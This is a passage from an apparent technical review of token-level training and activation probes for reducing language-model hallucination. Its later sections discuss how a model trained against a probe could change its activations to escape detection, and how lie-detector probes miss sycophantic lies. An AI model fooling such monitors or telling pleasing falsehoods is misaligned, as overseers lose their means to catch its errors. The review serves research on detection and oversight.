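| +1 for every faithful token | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Half the balanced reward | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
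| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of faithful tokens penalized | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Penalizing the whole claim cut the Q-Score by 15 points. In the Curie answer, this would penalize all eight tokens of "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910", so the date would account for only an eighth of the penalty. The drop is good evidence that locating the error precisely helps when a document is available. The weights for faithful tokens mattered as much. With a fixed weight of +1, the model wrote more claims but hallucinated in about half of its answers. With no reward, it wrote fewer claims and became less faithful, which the argument about saying less doesn't explain.

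### The apparent conflict with Binary RAR

Li and colleagues' binary reward looks much like Binary RAR, but it performed far worse. Models trained with it usually gave less informative financial answers than the untrained model. In five of six tests, it also led to a lower Q-Score than a reward for the share of correct claims. Chen and colleagues found that Binary RAR reduced false claims without hurting answer quality, while rewarding the share of correct claims did hurt quality.

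Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. In biographies, Binary RAR cut the number of claims by more than half but kept nearly all the correct ones. This is a large improvement in Chen and colleagues' measure, the share of claims that are false, but it would look like a failure under Li and colleagues' measures. Informativeness would be close to zero because few of the biographies would have as many claims as before, and many would still count as hallucinated because they contained five false claims on average.

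Binary RAR trains a model to answer from memory and penalizes only contradictions. Li and colleagues instead give the model a document and also penalize claims the document doesn't mention, so their binary reward gives the model more reason to leave claims out.

Chen and colleagues also took more precautions against short answers. They used a KL penalty, which Li and colleagues' formula for GRPO does not include, and stopped training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10 percent.

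So the two sets of results can both be right. Li and colleagues show that token-level credit can beat a binary reward when answers must follow a document, but not that it would beat Binary RAR on questions answered from memory. They sketch a version of BALTO that retrieves its own evidence, which would allow a direct comparison, but they haven't tested it.

### Does finer credit help by itself?

Wen and colleagues' method, RLFH, does answer questions from memory, and they varied only the level at which it assigns credit. The model being trained checks its own claims. It compares each one with Wikipedia and gives it one of five labels: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates the claim's importance from 1 to 5. The reward for truth is

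$$r = \alpha \, f(\text{truth label}) \, |g(\text{importance})|,$$

where f is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and α sets the strength. Important claims count for more because an error in one of them can lead to further errors. A separate reward for informativeness grows with the number and importance of the claims in a sentence, but each additional claim adds less.

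RLFH places the reward for truth on the last token of each claim, and PPO spreads it to earlier tokens. Although the reward is assigned to tokens, it is based on the truth of the whole claim and does not identify which word is wrong.

Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions that require combining facts, then tested them on similar questions, questions about Wikipedia passages, and biographies. The scores below are average FActScores, and the last three columns are for Qwen2.5-7B's biographies.

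| Reward given for | Score, Llama-3.1-8B | Score, Qwen2.5-7B | Biography prompts answered (%) | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.639 | 0.638 | 73.1 | 20.9 | 23.1 |
| Whole answer | 0.647 | 0.651 | 65.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Each sentence | 0.669 | 0.655 | 63.7 | 19.7 | 18.4 |
| Each claim | 0.686 | 0.668 | 59.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 |

Finer credit raised the score of both models. But Qwen also answered fewer prompts and gave fewer correct facts at each step, so part of its gain comes from saying less. Llama's results support finer credit better. Its biographies had 17.6 correct facts before training, 17.3 with claim-level rewards and 15.9 with response-level rewards. However, they also had more incorrect facts with claim-level rewards (11.0) than with response-level rewards (9.3).

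The choice of judge had a much larger effect on how much Llama said. When a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B checked the claims instead of Llama checking its own, Llama's biographies shrank to 6.8 correct facts, while their average accuracy stayed about the same.

Li and colleagues left RLFH out of their experiments because of its self-checking setup, and used fixed rewards for faithful tokens as a stand-in. The poor result for the +1 reward in their ablations is therefore evidence against one part of RLFH's design, but not against RLFH as a whole.

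### When the labels are wrong

Token-level credit only helps if the labels are accurate. Li and colleagues had people check BALTO's labels on 90 answers. BALTO's checker found 88.8 percent of the claims. It flagged 92.4 percent of the hallucinated ones, but only 81.3 percent of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. Within correctly flagged claims, 94.6 percent of the tokens it marked were part of the error. If the last two rates combine independently, roughly three-quarters of the penalized tokens are part of an error.

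The last two rows of the ablation table suggest that penalizing a faithful token does more harm than missing a hallucinated one, but the two tests didn't add the same number of mistakes. Faithful tokens are far more common, so mislabeling 20 percent of them creates many more errors. In the Curie answer, it would add three or four undeserved penalties to the single deserved one. BALTO's real checker is much more accurate than that. The result shows that mislabeling many faithful tokens is damaging, but not whether one undeserved penalty does more harm than one missed hallucination.

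FARCA, from August 2026, tries to detect unreliable verdicts. Xie and colleagues reason that a sound verdict should depend on particular evidence. A verifier first scores how well the evidence supports a claim, and the method converts the score to a number r between −1 and +1. The method then removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and scores the claim again. If r changes by Δ, the verdict gets a weight of

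$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right),$$

with σ as in DPO. The tokens of the claim then get the advantage

$$(1 - w)\,A + w\, r\, |A|,$$

where A is the advantage of the whole response. A token that belongs to several claims gets the average, and a token outside every claim keeps A.

Suppose a response reaches the correct final answer and gets A = +1, but its reasoning says that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910. The verifier gives that claim r = −0.9. If removing the sentence about the 1911 prize changes r to −0.1, then Δ is 0.8 and w is 0.96. The claim's advantage becomes −0.83, so training penalizes it. If the removal changes r only to −0.85, then w is 0.37, and the advantage stays positive at +0.30 because FARCA gives such a doubtful verdict too little weight to override the response's reward.

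In a pilot study with three verifiers, verdicts that depended more on the key evidence were more accurate. But the score can also change little for other reasons. Removing a sentence from one passage may have little effect if another passage confirms the same fact. If the model invents a detail that no passage mentions, there is no key sentence to remove. Even if the verifier scores that detail −0.9 both times, w is only 0.31, and the detail keeps an advantage of about +0.4. The formula can therefore reward invented details in an otherwise successful response.

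Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 factual questions together with mathematical problems. These are averages over four tests of hallucination:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.9 |
| GRPO, correct answer and format | 23.2 |
| FSPO | 20.0 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |
| FARCA, credit shared within each sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA, all verdicts fully trusted | 24.4 |

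Locating claims within a sentence and weighting the verdicts each added about one point, a modest gain on one small model. FARCA also scored 84.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 75.8 percent for GRPO on the same training data, even though both used ordinary GRPO for the mathematical problems. This suggests that something besides factual credit may have contributed to FARCA's gains.

### Token labels without reinforcement learning

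The methods described so far make the model write new answers during training and check each one. Two methods from 2026 instead use fixed text with labels prepared in advance.

TOPL, from July, teaches a model to recognize false tokens and relies on this to improve what it writes. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, use summaries into which another model has inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November". Because the errors are deliberate, the position of each one is known. Training has three steps:

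1. Replace the model's output layer with a small classifier that labels each token as right or wrong.
2. Train the classifier together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts the model while the original weights stay fixed.
3. Discard the classifier, keep the adapter and restore the original output layer.

The model is never trained to write the right token, so it's surprising that this helps at all. Huang and colleagues tested it on 11 sets of documents outside the training data. Another model scored each sentence of the summaries from 0 to 1 for how well the documents supported it.

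| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct summaries | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Lowering the probability of false tokens | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Classifying whole summaries | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Classifying tokens (TOPL) | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

Classifying tokens worked better than classifying whole summaries on all three models. The gap was largest on Llama, which is also the cleanest comparison because both versions adjusted the same layers there. But directly lowering the probability of false tokens did slightly better than TOPL on Llama.

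Qwen3-8B improved over the untrained model even when Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random. Random labels did much worse on the other two models, so their results are better evidence that the model learns from the labels. TOPL's training text is also unusual in that about a third of its tokens are false, compared with less than 3 percent in BALTO's financial answers.

PRISM, from April, changes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, including false ones. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, extract 3.3 million facts from about 266,000 example answers and give each sentence a risk between 0 and 1. A sentence inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on, if that is higher. When the model is too confident in a token from a risky fact, PRISM adds the penalty

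$$-\lambda \,\rho \log(1 - p),$$

where ρ is the risk, p is the token's probability and λ is a small constant.

The penalty applies only if the token is the model's first choice and would still be after PRISM multiplied its probability by 1 − ρ. Suppose a model gives "1910" a probability of 0.8 and "1911" a probability of 0.1. If the risk ρ is 0.3, the probabilities would become 0.56 and 0.22, so the penalty applies. If the risk is 0.7, they would become 0.24 and 0.38. "1911" would overtake "1910", so PRISM applies no penalty, and ordinary fine-tuning continues to make "1910" more likely. The rule is meant to keep training consistent with the example answer, but it exempts some of the facts most likely to be false.

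The improvements over ordinary fine-tuning were small. The average on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B, two of the four values of λ that Xu and colleagues tried gave a lower factual average than no penalty. The tests mostly involve short answers with supporting passages, so they can't show whether passing risk from sentence to sentence helps in long answers.

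### Where an error appears and what caused it

All these methods assume that the token to penalize is in the false claim, but an earlier token may have made the error likely. For example, once a model has written "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in", a year is almost certain to follow. If the model can't reliably produce the right year, it could have avoided the error by ending the sentence after "Chemistry" instead of writing "in".

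Suppose the rest of the answer is correct, and the model continues with "in" 90 percent of the time and ends the sentence 10 percent of the time. After "in", it picks the right year 20 percent of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, the expected reward before this choice is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. BALTO's weights don't depend on these probabilities.

| Token | Average response-level credit | BALTO |
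|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08 | 0 |
| Period after "Chemistry" | 1 − 0.28 = +0.72 | 0 |
| "1910" | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | −1 |
| "1911" | 1 − 0.20 = +0.80 | 0 |

Response-level credit makes the model more likely both to write "1911" and to stop before giving a year. BALTO only makes "1910" less likely. If the model hasn't learned which year is right, the probability taken from "1910" goes mostly to other wrong years.

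The best method may depend on the task. If a date is in a supplied document, the model can find it, so discouraging the sentence containing it would needlessly lose information. If the model must rely on memory and doesn't know the date, it is better to leave it out. But penalizing the visible error has side effects. BALTO's models made fewer claims even without a direct reward for stopping early.

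One error can also make later details false. Suppose the answer ends "in 1910, seven years after her physics prize". The true gap is eight years, so a checker that compares each detail with an encyclopedia would mark both "1910" and "seven" as false. But "seven" follows correctly from "1910", so penalizing it there teaches the model to subtract badly. An all-or-nothing reward gives "seven" no credit or blame on average, because the answer was already false once it said "1910".

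None of the five methods fully solves this. RLFH gives important claims more weight. PPO can assign blame to earlier tokens, but its accuracy depends on how well its additional model predicts the reward. PRISM records which sentences depend on each other, but it passes risk forward to the dependent sentence instead of tracing an error back to its source. Sampling several continuations from just before and just after "in" would directly estimate how much that word contributed, but it would require generating and checking much more text.

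## Where inside a model is the signal of truth?

Most of the methods described so far use a checker that reads the finished text, which takes time and money. The model that wrote the Curie answer computed thousands of numbers for each of its 26 tokens. If those numbers follow a different pattern at "1910" than at "1867", a very small program could find the false date as the model writes it, without searching the web.

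### Activations and linear probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations, from that token and the text before it. The activations at "1910" can therefore reflect "Marie Curie" and "Chemistry". The activations at the preceding word, "in", determine how likely "1910" is, so they may already contain signs of the error, but they don't show which year the model then picks.

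A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in DPO. In Llama-3.3-70B, h contains 8,192 numbers, so the probe has 8,193 parameters, compared with 70 billion in the model. Training the probe requires labeled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong, and doesn't change the language model.

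Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right answer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

### The exact answer tokens

Early studies mostly placed the probe at the last token of the answer or the last token of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, pointed out that an answer's correctness often depends on other tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", changing "Hartford" would make the answer wrong, but changing "iconic" wouldn't. They call tokens like "Hartford" the exact answer tokens and used another language model to find them.

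They trained probes on ten datasets with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUCs for two of the models on trivia questions and math problems.

| Position of the probe | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, math | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
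| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token gave the best result each time, although for Llama's trivia answers it was only 0.02 better than the last token. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again near the end. A probe that reads only the last token therefore loses information, sometimes a lot. The Curie answer has at least four exact answer tokens ("Warsaw", "1867", "1903" and "1910"), and a probe at the end would read the incorrect one, "1910", only because it comes last.

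The activations sometimes separated right answers from wrong ones even when the model usually answered incorrectly. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of questions that the model mostly got wrong.

However, a probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than a simple baseline, the model's lowest score for any of the exact answer tokens. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

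### Signals from the question, and statements that are neither true nor false

A strong signal at "Hartford" may come from other words. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by preventing later tokens from using the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". The probe's prediction stayed the same for some answers but flipped for others, where it must have depended on the question.

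They sorted the answers into two groups by whether the verdict flipped, so the difference between the groups in this test is expected. Better evidence is that, before sorting, their estimates of how much the question contributed to each verdict formed two clusters, one near zero. The groups also differed in subject matter. The verdict depended on the question mostly for well-known subjects, which the model usually got right. For obscure subjects, the probe relied mostly on the answer itself.

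Luo and colleagues used this distinction to improve detection. When they used the predicted group to adjust how much the answer tokens drew on the question, the AUC for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on one set of questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on another.

The distinction could also matter for training. Marie Curie is famous, so a probe at "1910" would probably draw on the connection between her name, the prize and the date. For a little-known chemist, the probe may instead be detecting something that invented answers have in common. Rewarding the model for a low probe score in the second case might teach it to invent answers that show less of that common feature.

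Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad challenge the common practice of sorting every statement into true or false. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model could have learned where Staakess is, yet ordinary true-or-false probes often classified such statements with high confidence. When applied to every token, these probes also labeled words like "the" and "of" with high confidence.

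Their alternative, sAwMIL, starts with a label for the whole statement and assumes that only a few of its tokens carry the signal. A first round of training finds the highest-scoring tokens, and a second trains the probe to pick them out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad build three such probes, for true, false and neither, and combine their outputs. The "true" and "false" probes learned directions that were far from opposite. By the measure used, they spanned 1.93 dimensions out of a possible two, while exact opposites would span one. A low score for "true" is therefore not the same as a high score for "false", and a developer who treats them as the same would penalize unfamiliar claims along with false ones.

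It's less certain what the third probe detects. Its examples all contain made-up words, so it may have learned to recognize strange names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that these examples need further validation. Their statements also follow fixed templates, unlike a biography, so the researchers could specify in advance which part could carry the signal.

### From claims to entities

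To train a probe for biographies, researchers need long answers with the errors marked. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, made the marking simpler by labeling entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, instead of claims. Unlike a reworded claim, an entity is a specific run of tokens in the answer.

They built the training data in four steps:

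1. A model answers thousands of questions that call for many specific details.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marks the entities in each answer and looks for evidence.
3. It labels each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two both count as hallucinated.
4. Every token in an entity gets that entity's label.

The labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84 percent. In another test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6 percent of them but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if ten entities in 100 were false, Claude would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 14.

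Even a correct label can cover too many tokens. In the span "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore let the probe find the important token, using the loss

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probe's score for token i, $y_i$ is the token's label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which is −ln p when the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) when it isn't. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside them. The first sum covers every token, and the second uses only the highest-scoring token in each span s.

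Suppose the vocabulary splits "born in 2002" into "born", "in", "20" and "02", and the probe gives them scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Without the weights, the first sum gives a loss of 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, so training pushes up the scores of the three harmless tokens. The second sum gives only 0.11, because one high score is enough. For a supported span, the second sum is small only if every score is low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and gradually concentrates on the most informative one.

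The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how much they differ. The adapters are LoRA adapters, as in TOPL, and are trained along with the probe. The last column gives the share of hallucinated entities the detector finds in the long answers when it also flags 10 percent of supported entities.

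| Method | Long answers (AUC) | Medical answers (AUC) | Trivia (AUC) | Found in long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 39 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 65 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 72 |

The probes improved most on the comparison method in long text, where checking claims takes the most work. But even with an AUC of 0.90, the better probe would catch only about seven of ten hallucinated entities in an answer with 100 entities, and would falsely flag nine correct ones. These figures depend on Claude's labels being correct. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for products. When they stopped a model's answer as soon as the probe scored any token too high, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

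A more complex probe may not help much. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported an AUC of 0.95 on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. But the share of hallucinated entities found at a 10 percent false alarm rate rose only from 69 to 70 percent. The paper lists accuracies identical to the AUCs to four decimal places, so one of the two columns may have been copied by mistake.

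Some errors lie in the connection between entities rather than in any one of them. If a model wrote that Marie Curie discovered penicillin, both the person and the substance would be real, but the connection would be false. In such cases, Claude sometimes labeled a longer phrase, which makes the boundaries of the error less clear.

### Does the signal belong to the model that wrote the text?

Obeso and colleagues tested whether these probes depend on the writer's own uncertainty by giving one model's answers to another model and running probes on the second model's activations. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the second model's own answers. The second model's activations can't contain the first model's unexpressed uncertainty, so much of the signal must come from the text and from what the second model has learned about the subject. Probes worked better on the activations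 of larger models, and all the probes found errors more easily in text from smaller models.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* extends this with TokenHD, a separate model that reads only the text and scores every token. It detects faulty reasoning, mostly in mathematics, rather than invented names. Four other models mark the wrong passages in each training solution, and the method learns how much weight to give each model because some are better at this than others. The learned weights raised the F1 score of the combined labels from 60.2 with a simple average to 78.2.

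The smallest TokenHD detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6 on a set of 500 math problems. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, scored 55.1. But the detector depended heavily on its training data. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.6 on those problems and 49.4 on programming tasks, and adding programming examples to its training raised the programming score to 73.6. The math score fell to 41.4 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions.

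These results can't show which approach finds errors better, because the two studies measured different errors in different ways. A linear probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation to generating text. TokenHD has to run a second model, but it can check text from commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read.

### RLFR: using probes as rewards

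The methods above only detect errors. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also uses probes to train the model, in a method called RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label both claims and attempted repairs, and trained four probes to reproduce its judgments from the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT.

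Each round of training works as follows:

1. One probe finds a span that makes a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the model must decide whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and then write a suitable passage.
4. The researchers run a frozen copy of the original model on that passage. A third probe reads the copy's activations to score a retraction, and a fourth does the same for a correction.
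5. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original model, one for readability and one for staying on topic.

For example, after writing that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series, the trained model added "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven. Reading rewards from probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

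RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but this figure includes the effects of running the probes while the model writes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer, which made later errors less likely. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves, and the remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself.

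| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10 |
| Untrained model with probes and inserted repairs | about 31 |
| Trained model with probes and repairs kept out of the answer | 31 |
| Trained model with probes, inserted repairs and best of 32 | 58 |

For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model would make 90 without the probes and 42 with the full system. The probes alone would reduce false claims more than the training alone. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, reports that inserting repairs has much of its effect even in an untrained model, accounting for about 25 points of the reduction.

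The small effect of training alone makes sense because the method rewards the tokens that repair a false claim but never directly penalizes the claim itself. Any reduction in new errors is therefore a side effect. The model didn't make fewer errors by saying less. Its answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred them to the original model's answers 50.9 percent of the time.

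The probes also missed many errors. At the chosen threshold they caught 56 percent of the trained model's false claims, and 85 percent of the claims they flagged were false. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22 percent, retracted 36 percent and handled the other 42 percent badly. The evaluation used much the same Gemini setup that produced the training labels, so mistakes common to both could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues did also audit the results by hand.

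### Does training on a probe spoil it?

A common objection is that a detector stays useful only as long as nobody trains against it. If the reward falls whenever a probe flags a claim as false, the model could learn to make fewer false claims, or it could keep making them while its activations change so that the probe no longer flags them. In the second case, the scores would look excellent, but the developer would have lost a way to monitor the model.

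RLFR's frozen copy is meant to prevent this. The reward depends on the copy's activations, so the trained model can't raise its score by changing its own activations, only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and found that the probes chose good repairs about as often as they did with the frozen copy. In their view, learning to write better repairs was easier than learning to fool the probe, though they add that this might change with more training.

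Even with the frozen copy, the model can still find text that the probes overrate, as it could with any learned reward. In one published example, a failed correction scored 0.785 out of 1. But the share of corrections that Gemini judged successful kept rising for most of the training, and it should have stopped rising if the model had mainly learned to exploit the probes. This is decent evidence against that explanation for one 12-billion-parameter model over 360 steps. However, the probes were also trained using Gemini, so it is not a fully independent judge.

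The experiment also didn't test the most worrying case, in which a developer penalizes the model each time a probe for false claims fires. The two probes of this kind remained useful, but they were never part of the reward. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also turns internal signals into a training reward, so the question now applies to more than one company's method.

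### What a probe can show about belief

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover some information about truth from a model's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B's activations that separated true from false statements across many subjects, but pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use such information. The model may treat a request for facts as a request for fiction, its earlier training may have rewarded it for confidently making things up, or its internal check may have little connection to the part that produces the words.

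A high score at "1910" can also mean different things. The activations may favor 1911, in which case the model could correct itself, or they may favor no particular year, in which case it would be better to retract the date. If the model's training text had consistently given 1910, the probe might have nothing to detect, even if many encyclopedias give a different year.

Probes may also respond to a property that is only correlated with truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines three such properties: how likely a statement is to appear in text, whether it agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether the model is complying with its training to be honest. One test describes a character in the instructions who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, then checks whether the probe scores "13" as true.

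Role-play gives some evidence that probes track more than the model's current output. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin and measured its activations on outdated ideas, such as an aether that carries light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model on answers written in character raised the scores of these ideas by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 percent of the time when challenged. A deeper form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the ideas 62 percent of the time.

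Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrowly harmful examples had made it misbehave across many topics. Its probe scores for false statements about historical atrocities and the people behind them rose by 0.28, but it defended false statements only 56 percent of the time. The activations moved more than twice as far as under the deeper character training, yet the model was no more likely to defend false statements. This comparison is rough because the statements differed between the experiments. They use "belief" as shorthand for the combination of probe scores and behavior, and they acknowledge that the probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood.

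The choice of training examples matters for the same reason. If a model answers every training question correctly, a probe can't learn to separate the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained probes on truthful answers and tested them where the model answered untruthfully. Probes in the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes matched the false output. Training on a model's own mistakes, as Obeso and colleagues do, avoids this ambiguity.

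Lies that please the user are especially hard for probes to detect. Ying and colleagues asked models science and math questions, then asked again after adding a supposed expert's preferred answer, and looked for cases where the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements barely detected these switches (AUC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds together, including this one, worked well on each, so the information was present in the model. Ordinary probes also did better on this test before the model's chat training than after it (0.74 versus 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama).

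If a press officer asked a model to write "1910" to match a misprinted brochure, a probe trained only on factual errors might not flag the date, even if the model would answer "1911" when asked neutrally.

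## Can a model be steered toward truth token by token without losing fluency?

When Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.3-70B's activations along a truth direction, its answers got slightly worse. But researchers have been steering models this way since 2023, and some have reported large gains. Steering changes the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it writes, but not the model's weights, so a developer can turn it up, down or off without retraining. It acts on individual tokens even when the labels used to find the direction describe whole answers.

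### Inference-Time Intervention: a push at every token

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier tokens. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a method, ITI, that trains a probe on every head and keeps the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. While the model writes, ITI shifts the output of those heads. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, write the shift as

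$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Here h is a head's output at the current token, d is the probe's weights, which point from false toward true, and α is the strength of the push. The probe learns from the last token of each example answer, with one label for the whole answer. ITI then applies this push at every token the model writes, including "the" and "of".

The main test was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. When models write their own answers, one grading model grades each answer for truth and another for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so researchers report a score that combines the two. ITI raised the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

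*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) later reran ITI on Llama-2-7B-chat. The share of true answers rose from 66.8 to 94.5 percent, but the share of informative answers fell from 99.5 to 80.6 percent. The paper's combined score, the product of the two, rose from 66.5 to 76.1. This product can mislead because refusals raise the share of true answers and lower the share of informative ones. Even so, the figures imply that ITI increased the share of answers that were both true and informative, from at most 66.8 percent to at least 75.0 percent.

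### DoLa: comparing early and late layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, tried to bring out what a model knows without any labels for truth. A model normally predicts the next token from its final layer, but its output layer can also turn an earlier layer's activations into a prediction. Predictions of grammatical words tend to settle early, while predictions of names and dates often keep changing until the last few layers. DoLa therefore favors tokens that gained probability late. It gives each token x the score

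$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge 0.1 \max_w q_N(w), \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In DoLa, $q_N$ is the final layer's probability for the token, and $q_M$ is an earlier layer's. At each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. The new probabilities are proportional to $q_N/q_M$.

Suppose that, at the end of the Curie answer, the final layer gives "1910" a probability of 0.5 and "1911" a probability of 0.4, while the earlier layer gives them 0.25 and 0.05. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 2 and 8, so DoLa gives "1911" an 80 percent chance. The cutoff keeps the sentence grammatical. If "radium" rose from 0.0001 in the earlier layer to 0.02 in the final one, its ratio would be 200, and without the cutoff the model would almost certainly write "in radium". Where "the" has a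 probability of 0.95 in both layers, the cutoff removes every alternative.

On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the combined scores of four LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points and added at most 8 percent to the time per token. In one answer, it corrected the date the Declaration of Independence was signed from July 4 to August 2, 1776. GPT-4 rated the grammar and cohesion of DoLa's answers at least as high as those of ordinary answers for three of the four models, and almost the same for the largest. However, DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty. It also needs a model whose layers hold different knowledge. On the 335-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium, it lowered accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a news article from 41.0 to 22.2 percent.

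### How a larger push breaks the sentence

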